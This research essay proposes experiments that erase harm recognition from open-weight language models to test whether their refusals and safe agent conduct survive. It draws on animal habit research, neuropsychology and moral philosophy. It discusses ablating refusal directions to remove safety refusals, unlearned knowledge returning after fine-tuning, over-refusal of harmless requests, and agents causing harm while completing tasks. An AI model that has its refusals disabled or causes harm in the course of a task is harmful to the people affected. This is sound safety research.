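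An employer may need the same model to ignore religion when choosing whom to interview and to recognize a hijab when advising on the dress code. Erasing knowledge of religion from the whole model would help with the first task but harm the second, so a developer would do better to erase it only while the model is choosing whom to interview.

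## An experiment that would test survival directly

A full test would start with a model that reliably declines harmful requests, remove its ability to recognize harm, and measure how much of its good conduct remains. If the removal were perfect, the model couldn't selectively refuse harmful requests, but it might still have a tendency to avoid harm that nothing triggers. Researchers should therefore tell the model in plain words which requests are harmful and check whether its good conduct returns.

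### Habits and goals in rats

Animal psychologists have a well-tested procedure, called outcome devaluation, for telling whether an animal acts to get an outcome or out of habit. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may want the food, or it may press because its surroundings have come to trigger pressing. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then conditioned an aversion to the lever food in one group and to the second food in a control group. When returned to the lever, the rats averse to the lever food pressed less than the control group.

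The lever produced no food during the test, so the rats couldn't taste the food again and learn that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with the food's new value. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a weaker aversion in the control group can't explain the difference.

A habit persists even after its reward loses value. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that kept pressing a lever for pellets they would have rejected if offered. The amount of training alone doesn't determine whether an animal acts out of habit or to get the reward. Rats formed a habit after about 360 rewarded presses in one procedure, but were still working for the food after about 1,050 in another, where a tone signaled when pressing could earn food.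 *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people through long practice. So researchers can't assume that a model's refusals are habits just because developers trained it heavily to refuse.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a devaluation test for AI agents. Researchers would train an agent to earn rewards, make one reward worthless, either silently or by telling the agent, and then test the agent without feedback.

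To test refusal, researchers could change an act's effects while keeping the request the same. Suppose in a fictional workplace, a cleaning fluid called velmarin gives off a deadly gas, and a user asks the model to spray it in an occupied room. Researchers then add a notice that the manufacturer has changed the formula and the gas is now harmless. A model that refuses in order to prevent harm should now help, while one that refuses out of habit should keep refusing. Researchers need to invent the substance because a model has good reason to distrust a user who claims that a known poison, such as arsenic, is now safe.

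### Choosing the knowledge and the models

Harm recognition is the best kind of value knowledge to remove, because refusal seems to depend on it more than on the category "moral". Removing dangerous facts would mainly make a model less able to help. The model should keep ordinary facts, such as what arsenic does to the body. A smaller pilot could remove only the recognition of privacy violations, whose direction is the furthest from those of other harms. If the model still refused other harmful requests, that would show its ability to refuse was intact.

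The experiment needs open-weight models that refuse often and can handle multi-step tasks. OLMo refuses too rarely. Two candidates are gpt-oss-20b, which writes out its reasoning, and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B, which *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested as an agent along with three other models. Researchers would first find the layer at which each model determines whether to refuse, because removing harm recognition after that layer would not test whether refusal survives without it.

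They would then fit a LEACE eraser at each layer in turn and apply it at every position. They should fit it on pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless. For example, Reblitz-Richardson pairs instructions for making a dangerous toxin at home with instructions for storing cleaning chemicals safely. Such pairs make the eraser less likely to remove a topic or writing style instead of the concept of harm. Repeating the experiment with a second removal method, such as a nonlinear eraser, would show whether the result depends on one method's side effects.

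### Checking that the knowledge is gone

To check the removal, researchers would ask the altered model whether each request could hurt someone and who would be worse off. They would also train strong nonlinear classifiers on the activations from all positions together, up to the layer where the model decides. Both checks should include cases unlike those used for the removal, such as other languages, harms that appear only in a tool's output, and whole categories of harm the researchers held back.

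A further check would test how easily the knowledge comes back. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* cites several studies in which removed knowledge returned after fine-tuning on a few related or even unrelated examples. If training on unrelated text restored harm recognition, the removal had only suppressed it. If harm recognition returned quickly after training on examples of harm, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might have worked out the judgments again from scratch.

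Research on human habits shows why an average score isn't enough. In earlier experiments, people ate one snack until they were full and then could earn more of it. Many kept responding, and some researchers concluded that they had formed a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected in *The evaluation of devaluation* that these people still wanted the snack. They had 107 students press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money, then announced that one of the two would now cost them money. This time, 71 students clearly adjusted their responses. Those who adjusted less tended to rate the devalued prize as less unpleasant, although the correlation between how well devaluation had worked and how much behavior changed was only 0.32.

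Incomplete devaluation can look like habit, and incomplete removal of value knowledge could likewise look like survival of the behavior. Researchers should therefore record whether the altered model can still identify the harm in each request. If its remaining refusals are concentrated among the requests it still identifies as harmful, the behavior hasn't survived the loss of the knowledge.

### Measuring more than refusal

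Researchers could test the altered model on single requests using similarly worded pairs and Reblitz-Richardson's severity ladder, which has five steps, from help with a monthly budget to help laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. The ladder would show whether the model still becomes less willing to help as requests get worse.

Researchers also need tasks that take many steps. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* used matched pairs of harmful and harmless tasks from three existing tests: 101 from AgentHarm (online services and other tools), 65 from LPS-Bench (longer computer tasks), and 150 from SafeAgentBench (household manipulation). *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) matches its cases especially closely, giving an agent the same web address once with a request to use the page for something harmful and once with a request to summarize it.

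Other tasks should be legitimate but possible to carry out in harmful ways. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) scores coding tasks separately for whether the agent finished the work and whether a particular harm occurred. Four agents finished the work in 95.1% of cases, but in 58.2% of all cases they also caused the harm. They finished without causing it in only about 37%, which leaves little room to measure a decline in safe behavior. Researchers should therefore select tasks that the intact model usually completes safely, then run those tasks again to measure the baseline. Without the second run, lucky successes would inflate the baseline, and the altered model would seem to have declined even if its behavior had not changed.

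An agent can also avoid harm because it can't do the task. *Lumen-bench* (2026) pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that need the same tool, such as paying a bribe and paying an authorized invoice. Neither Claude Haiku 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro took any harmful actions in these pairs, but Haiku completed only 61 of the 110 harmless requests, while Gemini completed all of them. Gemini's record is therefore much better evidence of restraint. After removing value knowledge from a model, researchers should count a harmful task as declined only if the model completes the harmless version.

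The experiment should include a habit that doesn't require recognizing harm, such as always asking permission before deleting a file. Losing this habit would suggest that the removal had damaged more than the model's ability to recognize harm.

### Controls for damage

Researchers would compare each altered model with an unaltered copy and with copies that had lost something else. Removing random directions is the usual control, but how informative it is depends on the eraser. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, tested this by erasing grammatical relations from BERT, which could originally predict 94% of words correctly:

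| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy, grammar erased | Accuracy, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 9% | 5% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79% | 94% |
| LEACE | 41 | 87% | 94% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than removing the concept, so we can't infer anything about grammar from the drop. The other two methods gave a clear result.

An eraser for harm would probably remove few directions, so erasing random directions is too weak a control. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that unlearning along a refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless instructions or stop refusing harmful ones, depending on the method, while a random direction had only a marginal effect. Researchers should therefore also erase an unrelated concept that the model relies on, such as verb tense. The two erasures should remove the same number of directions and make the model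 worse at predicting ordinary text by a similar amount. Scores on general knowledge and on the harmless tasks would show any remaining damage.

Researchers would reverse the harm signal in another copy of the model. If the model still refuses after the signal is removed, but its refusals change when the signal is reversed, then it can use the signal but has other information that is enough for refusal without it. If neither intervention affects refusal, refusal probably doesn't depend on the targeted signal.

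### The number of cases

Suppose the intact model declines 95% of harmful tasks and the researchers want to detect a fall to 85%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.95 and *p*₂ = 0.85, the formula gives 137 cases, and a slightly more cautious version gives 141, so about 140 are enough. Of the three sets of matched tasks, only SafeAgentBench is that large. With AgentHarm's 101 pairs, the experiment could reliably detect a fall from 95% to about 83%, and with LPS-Bench's 65, a fall to about 79%.

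A small study can miss a large drop, so failing to find one is not evidence of survival. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore sets in advance how small a change must be to count as no change. In this experiment, researchers could require that the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests shrink by less than 10 percentage points. If the true rates stay at 95% and 5%, showing this would take about 150 requests of each kind, while a 5-point limit would take about 600 of each.

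These figures assume that the intact and altered models' answers are independent. Both models would answer the same requests, so the paired analysis that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for comparing models could reduce the figures. Rewording a request adds much less information than writing a new one, so researchers should treat all versions of a request as a single case when calculating uncertainty.

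Scoring errors have a larger effect. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, an AI judge agreed with a human on 86% of outputs. If a judge made errors 14% of the time in each direction, a fall from 95% to 85% would be measured as a fall from about 82% to 75%, and the study would need about 500 cases per group. Tasks whose results a program can check avoid most of this problem.

### Four possible results

The numbers in this table are invented. "Familiar" requests involve common kinds of harm in typical wording, and "new" ones involve unusual harms or invented substances. The last column gives the share of legitimate multi-step tasks that the model finishes without causing harm.

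| Result | Familiar: harmful refused | Familiar: harmless refused | New: harmful refused | New: harmless refused | Tasks finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 95% | 5% | 90% | 6% | 80% |
| Helps with everything | 6% | 4% | 5% | 4% | 30% |
| Refuses everything | 96% | 94% | 95% | 95% | 3% |
| Survives on familiar cases only | 88% | 7% | 12% | 9% | 38% |
| Survives everywhere | 92% | 6% | 87% | 7% | 77% |

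Each result has explanations that further tests could separate:

| Result | Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with everything | The removal also broke the ability to refuse | See whether the model still declines unanswerable questions |
| Refuses everything | A damaged model falls back on refusing | Erase an unrelated concept, or tell the model that a request is harmless |
| Survives on familiar cases only | The model follows a proxy cue | Break the link between the cue and harm |
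| Survives on familiar cases only | Refusal is a fixed habit | Change what the act does but keep its wording |
| Survives everywhere | The removal was incomplete | Use stronger classifiers and a second removal method |
| Survives everywhere | The model works out the judgment afresh | Compare answers with and without written reasoning |

Researchers would separate harm from its proxy cues by writing harmful requests in everyday words and harmless requests, such as a question about disposing of old rat poison, in alarming language. They would balance the set so that no word or topic predicts harm. Some harmless requests should contain rare technical terms, because a model can learn to refuse whatever is unfamiliar. If discrimination (*d′*) falls to zero on this set but remains high on ordinary requests, the model was relying on the cues.

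Incomplete removal could also produce the third result if the eraser missed some familiar requests. In a fifth pattern, the model would distinguish harmful from harmless requests in new cases but not in familiar ones. This would almost certainly mean that the eraser removed only knowledge of the kinds of harm used to fit it.

The altered model could also use written reasoning to work out from its remaining facts that a request is harmful. To detect this, researchers would have gpt-oss-20b answer the same requests with and without reasoning. If it treats harmful and harmless requests differently only after reasoning, it has probably rebuilt the judgment from those facts. This would suggest that the model still tends to act on such judgments, but it wouldn't count as good conduct without value knowledge.

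### Giving the judgment back

Supplying the missing information has a precedent in *Amnesic Probing*, where Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased a property from BERT and then added the correct labels back to check whether losing that property explained the damage. Erasing broad parts of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, and restoring the labels raised it to 97%. For grammatical relations, accuracy fell to 7% and recovered only to 74%, so the eraser had probably removed other useful information too.

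However, Elazar and colleagues retrained the model's final stage to use the labels, so the model's recovery doesn't show that the original was ready to use them. If researchers retrained a model to refuse requests with a harm label, they would be teaching it the conduct they wanted to test. Telling the model in words that a request is harmful requires no training, so if its good conduct returns at once, the altered model must already have had whatever produces that conduct.

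The researchers would insert a note before each request. Half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones would get a note such as "Carrying out this request would seriously injure someone," and the rest would get one saying that nobody would be hurt. Unlike the example analysis for gpt-oss, the notes shouldn't recommend refusing.

The eraser must not edit the note, because it could also remove the meaning of "injure". These models process text from left to right, so a note placed before the request can't pick up information from it. Researchers would erase the concept of harm only at the words of the request and leave later positions unedited, so that the note can influence the decision. They would first confirm that this narrower erasure still prevents the model from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones when there is no note.

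Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the altered model refuses 5% of requests that come without a note, 90% of those with the warning and 5% of those with the reassurance, regardless of their content. The tendency to refuse harmful requests would then have survived the loss of the ability to recognize them. If the warning had no effect, the removal would appear to have destroyed both.

A null result would need more checks. Schulz and Scheuber point out that some models, especially small ones, may be unable to use a description they are given, so researchers should first test for this ability on an unrelated task. They could also ask the altered model what the note implies for the people involved. The intact model should get the same notes, since it may ignore them too, as Claude Mythos 5 did with the clarifications about its target. If the intact model ignores the notes, the task can't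 show what the altered model has lost.

In multi-step tasks, the note could arrive in a tool's output after the model has started work. For example, it might say that the next command will expose customers' medical records. A model that still tends to avoid harm should stop or find another way to finish the task. This is harder than refusing at the start, because the model has to give up a plan already under way.

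### Whether the model only obeys the label

A model might refuse after the warning just because the warning sounds like an order, or because refusals usually follow such warnings in its training text. Schulz and Scheuber raise a similar concern about experiments that induce emotional states in models. They reviewed 43 studies, and none of those on models trained on text had tested whether the model was simply continuing the text as expected.

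As a first check, the researchers could add neutral notes to some requests, written in the same official tone, saying that the request is unusually long or belongs to category B. If the model refuses these too, it is reacting to being warned. The researchers could also give the harm notes to a model with the same pretraining that was trained to follow instructions but never trained to refuse harmful requests. If that model refused just as often, the altered model's refusals would be weak evidence of a tendency acquired in safety training.

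The user could also ask the model to ignore the note. This request doesn't make the act less harmful, so a model concerned with harm should still refuse. A neutral note, such as one asking for one-sentence answers, would show how readily the model ignores a note when asked. If it ignores the neutral note but still acts on the warning, simple obedience probably doesn't explain the refusal. But safety training may have taught the model never to ignore the word "harmful", so the refusal could still be a habit tied to that word.

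To rule that out, researchers could return to outcome devaluation and use an invented word. They would tell the altered model that requests marked "tolvic" lead to serious injuries, and check that it refuses them. They would then tell it that a new safety device prevents the injuries, leave the mark in place, and give no feedback on its answers. If the model had been refusing because of the injuries, it should start helping, whereas a model that had only learned to refuse marked requests would keep refusing.

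## What dependence shows about knowledge and motivation

Suppose researchers removed a model's ability to recognize harm, and the model then stopped refusing harmful requests. Knowing about harm and being moved to avoid it could still be separate parts of the model, because the refusals would also stop if the second part relied on input from the first.

### A recognizer that feeds a motivator

In some buildings, a smoke detector turns on the sprinklers. If someone removes the detector, the sprinklers stay off during a fire, although nothing is wrong with them. The sprinklers depend on the detector, but the two are separate devices.

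A model could work the same way. Let a recognizer identify a share *r* of harmful requests, and let a motivator turn a share *m* of the identified ones into refusals. To keep things simple, assume that neither part ever responds to a harmless request. A test of knowledge then gives *K* = *r*, and a test of conduct gives *D* = *rm*. Removing a part completely sets its share to zero:

| | Knowledge (*K*) | Conduct (*D*) |
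|---|---|---|
| Both parts work | 1 | 1 |
| Motivator removed | 1 | 0 |
| Recognizer removed | 0 | 0 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

The parts for knowledge and motivation are fully separate, but no removal leaves conduct intact without knowledge. A model with a single part for both tests could produce the same results if conduct demanded more of that part, because light damage would spoil only conduct and heavy damage would spoil both. Failing to find conduct without knowledge is therefore no evidence that knowledge and motivation are the same thing.

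Partial damage is more informative. Suppose one altered model has *r* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.2, so it scores 0.9 on knowledge and 0.18 on conduct. Another has *r* = 0.5 and *m* = 1, so it scores 0.5 on both. The first model knows more but behaves worse. No single quantity can explain this if increasing it never lowers either score. Researchers could therefore show that recognition and motivation are separate by weakening each in a different model, without finding a model that behaves well with no value knowledge. The studies that weakened models' moral verdicts measured little or no conduct, so they can't provide an example of the second model.

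A model could also fail the knowledge test without having lost the knowledge. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, represents a mind as a diagram of paths from inputs to outputs, and assumes that breaking any path a task needs will stop the task. In such a diagram, one path would run from the model's harm recognizer to its answers about harm, and another from the recognizer to its refusals. Breaking only the first would leave a model that refuses harmful requests but can't say that they are harmful. Its behavior would seem to have survived the removal of value knowledge, but the recognizer would still be working.

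### What a reverse case would add

Psychologists faced a similar problem with memory. In the 1960s, the dominant theory was that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. A patient known as HM fitted this theory well. After surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, he could still repeat a string of digits but could not form new long-term memories. The theory implied that no one could lose short-term memory and still form new long-term memories.

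Elizabeth Warrington described a patient, KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Davies's *Double Dissociation* recounts that her colleague Tim Shallice at first told her this was theoretically impossible. Psychologists came to favor a theory with a route into long-term memory that bypassed the short-term store. The older theory had already treated the two stores as distinct, but KF's case added evidence about how they were connected.

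If a model lost harm recognition but still refused harmful requests selectively, that would show that it can refuse them without harm recognition. It would still need some information about harm, such as a proxy cue, to distinguish harmful requests from others.

The other route need not include a motive. If the model refuses out of a habit tied to the word "poison", it would keep refusing requests that contain the word even if researchers removed the motivator too, so its refusals wouldn't show that a motive had survived. Similarly, Davies notes that patients sometimes perform a task at a normal level after an injury by using their intact abilities in a new way, so a normal score doesn't show that they used the normal process.

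Removing a refusal direction stops a model from declining harmful requests, but this may only disconnect a motive from its usual expression, as a person who has lost their voice can't object aloud but may still mind. Models that lose their safety refusals can still decline other requests, but this doesn't show that the removal eliminated a motive, or that the models ever had one.

### The debate over double dissociations

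The sprinkler example shows that separate parts can fail to produce a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists have also argued for decades about the opposite error of inferring separate parts from a double dissociation that has another cause.

A difference in task difficulty can explain a single dissociation. Finding a second patient with the opposite pattern seems to rule this out, but Shallice showed that it depends on which scores researchers compare. Suppose that one ability supports two tasks. Performance on task 1 stays high until the damage is severe and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily:

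| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with moderate damage | 95% | 60% |
| Patient with severe damage | 10% | 30% |

The numbers are invented. The moderately damaged patient does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the severely damaged patient does better on task 2 than on task 1, even though they differ only in how badly the same ability is damaged. Shallice therefore requires a crossover between patients, in which each outscores the other on one task. The two partly damaged models above meet this requirement. Davies adds that a crossover matters more than whether each patient's better score falls in the normal range.

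John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter pattern in 1988, the reversed association, in which both scores rise together in one comparison, but one rises while the other falls in a second comparison. If both scores depend on a single process, and each always moves in one direction as that process improves, they can't show both patterns. A reversed association therefore rules out a single process.

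Dunn and Kirsner also held that the processes behind such a pattern must be independent. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, disproved this with a counterexample. Suppose the score on task 1 is the sum of two processes, *p*₁ + *p*₂, and the first determines the second, with *p*₂ = −*p*₁². The score is then *p*₁ − *p*₁², which rises until *p*₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on task 2 is *p*₁, a change from 0.2 to 0.5 raises both scores, while a change from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the second and lowers the first. So even this strict pattern would show only that value knowledge and conduct involve more than one process, and one process might still control the other.

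Experiments on artificial networks raised a more basic doubt. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, studied a network that learned to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. One set of connections produced a rough version of the meaning, and a second, looping set refined it. Davies reports that removing 20% of the first set severely impaired abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the looping connections impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. The network used all its connections for both kinds of word, although, as *Commentary on Thomas* points out, standard reasoning would infer a separate module for each. Concrete words relied more on the refining loop because they had more features of meaning.

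Results from a language model could mislead researchers in the same way. The model might judge a short description mostly from a quick first reading, but need to keep information active over many steps to behave well through a long task. Damaging each process separately could produce a double dissociation between moral judgment and conduct, even if neither process was specific to values.

Plaut's network at least had two kinds of connections with different jobs. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, obtained a double dissociation in a network with no separate parts at all. It drew curves by repeatedly applying

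*x*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *λx*<sub>*n*</sub>(1 − *x*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

where *λ* sets the strength of the feedback. Below 2 the network draws a spiral, and above 2 it draws a loop. Suppose that it uses 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Damage that weakens all feedback by 5% lowers 2.05 to about 1.95, so the network can no longer draw loops. Damage that strengthens feedback by 5% raises 1.95 to about 2.05, and it loses spirals instead. Every unit contributes equally to both tasks.

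The proof that a single quantity can't produce a crossover assumes that more of the quantity never makes either score worse. Here, stronger feedback helps with loops but prevents spirals, so the proof doesn't apply. Similarly, more overall caution in a model might improve its refusals of harmful requests but worsen its answers to moral questions, if the model began declining those too. Researchers could then mistake a change in caution for evidence that knowledge and motivation are separate.

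*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* demonstrates the opposite error with a simple electrical system that researchers damaged systematically. It concludes that double dissociations typically won't reveal the parts of a system even when it has them.

Chater concludes that double dissociation can't serve as a general principle for discovering how a mind is organized, and that each finding must be judged on its own merits. Davies agrees that no rule lets us infer separate parts from a double dissociation, but he thinks critics are attacking a rule that few neuropsychologists ever held. In his view, a double dissociation is ordinary evidence, which supports whichever theory best explains it together with the other evidence. That seems right for language models too. Researchers can inspect a model's parts directly, so they can check explanations that would remain speculative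 for a patient.

### Uncorrelated directions

The term "double dissociation" has recently acquired a weaker meaning. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, reports one in three chat models that answered moral questions phrased in terms of either a rule or an act's effects. Shi found one direction that tracked the phrasing and another that tracked whether the act was acceptable. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first direction correlated 0.90 with phrasing and 0.03 with acceptability, while the second correlated 0.02 with phrasing and 0.86 with acceptability.

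These figures show that researchers can read the two properties separately, not that either can survive the other's removal. When Shi ablated the directions, the selective effects were close to zero, and Shi doesn't claim that the model depends on either direction. Adding the phrasing direction did change the model's verdicts.

The low correlations also result partly from the design. Shi used equal numbers of examples for every combination of phrasing and acceptability, so the two properties were unrelated in the data. A direction that correlates at 0.90 with one of them can't correlate above about 0.44 with the other. The observed 0.03 is well below that, but the design guaranteed much of the separation. Both properties also concern moral questions and verdicts, so the result is less relevant here than the uncorrelated directions for harm and refusal that several studies have found. Those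 studies don't settle whether either can survive the loss of the other.

### People with brain damage

The best-known human example of the forward direction is a patient called EVR, who began to behave badly in social and practical matters after surgeons removed a tumor from the underside of his frontal lobes. *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge* (Saver and Damasio, 1991) reports that EVR did as well as healthy people on a test about the consequences of social acts. According to Greene and Haidt (2002), patients like him keep abstract social knowledge but make disastrous decisions in real life, mostly harming themselves. These patients also show abnormal bodily signs of emotion and do poorly on a gambling task that simulates real decisions.

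Their knowledge may be less complete than these tests suggest. In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, 20 patients with damage to this part of the brain were worse than healthy volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion, while nine with frontal damage elsewhere were not. A patient might know that humiliating a colleague is cruel but not notice that the colleague looks humiliated. The patient would then fail to recognize a particular case of cruelty, much as a model might condemn poisoning but fail to recognize a poisoner's purpose.

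The age at which damage occurs also matters. Greene and Haidt contrast EVR with two people whose prefrontal damage occurred before they were 16 months old. As adults they had normal basic intellectual abilities but behaved very badly, and unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. These cases don't show that knowledge and conduct are one ability in adults, because two parts can operate independently but depend on each other during learning, as Davies points out about reading. A child who doesn't respond to punishment or to other people's distress may never learn what those reactions teach. Experiments on filtered training data have the same limitation, since they also intervene during learning.

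Frontotemporal dementia comes closer to removing the knowledge. The disease destroys tissue in the frontal lobes and at the front of the temporal lobes, and patients often behave inappropriately. In *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, Zahn, Green and colleagues (2017) tested 19 patients and 19 healthy people. In one task, participants saw a word such as "adventurous" and chose which of two other words, "courage" or "controlled", was more closely related to it. Sixteen patients scored below the normal range. In another task, participants chose the more likely consequence of an act, such as ignoring an employer's requests. Nine patients scored below the normal range for long-term consequences.

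Zahn and colleagues conclude that many patients behave badly because they no longer know what is appropriate, rather than because they can't restrain themselves. Earlier studies suggested otherwise. In one that the paper discusses, all 16 patients could describe the possible consequences of their behavior, but 12 were not very concerned about them. The interviews may have asked about familiar rules, which patients can still repeat after losing the ability to predict what would happen in a new situation. However, Zahn and colleagues didn't compare each patient's test scores with that patient's conduct, and the disease often damages frontal areas too, so the link between lost knowledge and bad behavior is plausible but indirect.

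The loss is also rarely specific to social or moral knowledge. Zahn and others reported in 2009 that patients with low activity at the front of the right temporal lobe had particular trouble with social concepts. But Rouse, Halai and colleagues (2024), in *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection*, tested 48 patients on many kinds of concepts and found that losses of social and other knowledge were severe and closely correlated. A patient who has forgotten what "rude" means has often forgotten what many ordinary objects are. In a language model, such a broad loss would count as general damage.

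*A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia*, by Rouse, Binney and colleagues (2024), explains these findings in a way very similar to the chain. Social knowledge depends on the front of both temporal lobes, and frontal areas use it to select and control behavior. Damage to either can make someone behave badly. For example, a grandparent who no longer understands what a child's tears mean won't offer comfort, and one who can't tell their own grandchild from other children may hug a stranger's child. In both cases, the wish to comfort a grandchild could be intact. Consistent with this account, behavior changes about equally often whether the disease mainly affects the temporal or the frontal lobes.

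None of these patients shows the reverse, which would be intact behavior despite lost knowledge. The closest cases are people who had the front of one temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. They have mild trouble recognizing emotions and a mild loss of knowledge about people, but Rouse and colleagues report no evidence of the changes in social behavior that occur in dementia. However, these patients keep most of the knowledge, probably because the other temporal lobe also stores it. Their epilepsy may also have moved some functions to other parts of the brain before the operation. These cases show that people can still behave well after a small loss of knowledge, which the chain also predicts.

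Patients with brain damage can show what kinds of failure are possible, but they can't establish how a language model is organized. Inferences from brain damage assume that everyone's mind had the same basic structure beforehand, and a similar assumption is doubtful for neural networks. Davies describes a simulation in which different training settings changed how much networks relied on each of two reading routes, so losing one route would impair some networks much more than others. Refusal likewise appears to draw on different moral content in OLMo and Llama. However, researchers can choose exactly what to remove from a model, keep an intact copy, and repeat the experiment, none of which is possible with a stroke.

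### Belief, desire and moral judgment

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether knowledge and motivation are separate. Humeans, named after David Hume, hold that beliefs and desires are distinct and that action needs both. Believing that an act would poison someone leads a person to refuse only if they also want people not to be poisoned. In terms of the chain, belief is the recognizer and desire is the motivator. A Humean would expect good conduct to stop when the belief is gone, even though the desire remains. A model that stopped refusing after losing harm recognition would therefore fit the Humean view, the theory that separates knowledge and motivation most sharply.

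Opponents hold that sincerely judging an act to be wrong itself gives a person some motivation to avoid it, without any further desire. In John McDowell's version, the way a good person sees a situation, such as a friend's distress, is enough to move them to help, and someone who isn't moved doesn't see it in quite the same way.

Patients like EVR and models that attack people they say would be harmed look like counterexamples to the view that moral judgment motivates. Defenders of the view can reply that someone who calls an act wrong without feeling any motivation to avoid it is only reporting what other people call wrong. This reply has some force for language models, which learned moral words by predicting human text. Humeans can answer that some models apply those words correctly to new cases and revise their verdicts when the facts change. If that doesn't count as moral judgment because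 the motivation is missing, the view is true only by definition.

Michael Smith defends a more cautious version, that moral judgments motivate people to the extent that those people are rational. His version allows that people who are depressed, weak-willed or brain-damaged may judge an act right without being motivated to do it. It is also hard to test on a language model, because a critic would first have to show that the model is rational in the relevant sense.

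The two partly damaged models would count somewhat against McDowell's version. If clear recognition moves an agent to act, the model that recognizes more harm should behave better, but it behaves worse. McDowell could reply that answering more questions correctly is not the kind of recognition he means. The disagreement would then be about what counts as knowledge, and experiments that measure knowledge with questions or probes couldn't settle it.

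### Acting well without moral concepts

Smith also distinguishes between two things a good person might care about: doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be, and particular things such as a friend's welfare or keeping a promise. He uses the distinction against philosophers who deny that moral judgment itself motivates. When good people change their minds about what is right, their motivation usually changes too. To explain this, his opponents seem to have to say that good people have a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith considers it a kind of fetish to help a friend only because of such a desire.

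Sigrún Svavarsdóttir and others have replied that a person can have both kinds of concern. Someone who loves their friends may still need a general desire to do right when they feel nothing for a stranger, or when they don't know what they ought to do.

Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel, seems to act well without that backup. He is traveling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and he believes, as his society taught him, that helping Jim is a form of theft. He decides to turn Jim in, but when two men come looking for runaways, he lies to protect Jim. Then he scolds himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

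In 1974, Jonathan Bennett described Huck's decision to help Jim as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which sympathy won. He didn't conclude that feelings are always a better guide, since they can be narrow or mistaken too. Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. In her view, he responds to the fact that Jim is a person, which makes helping him right, even though Huck couldn't say so. She therefore thinks Huck deserves moral praise, which he wouldn't if he had acted on a passing mood.

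Huck is an imperfect model for the experiment because he keeps his moral concepts and applies them wrongly. Suppose instead that researchers removed concepts such as "wrong", "duty" and "fair" from a language model, but left it able to recognize that someone would suffer. They then ask it for help with poisoning a relative, and with cheating on an exam in a way that makes nobody suffer. The prediction depends on what the model's good conduct rests on:

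| Basis of good conduct | Poisoning | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| A desire that people not suffer | Refuses | Helps |
| A desire to do what is right as such | Helps | Helps |
| Moral judgment that itself motivates | Helps | Helps |
| Responding to what makes acts wrong, as Arpaly's Huck does | Refuses | Refuses if it still recognizes the deception |

The Humean view appears in two rows because it requires a desire, but not a particular one. A general desire to do right would remain after the removal, but the model could no longer tell when that desire applied. If the model helped with both requests, researchers couldn't tell whether it had kept this unused desire or had lost a judgment that directly motivated its behavior.

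If the model refused the poisoner, that wouldn't prove the Humean view either, because McDowell could say that recognizing suffering is enough to move the model, without a separate desire. But unless the refusal was just a habit, it would show that the model's good conduct toward potential victims doesn't require the concept of wrongness.
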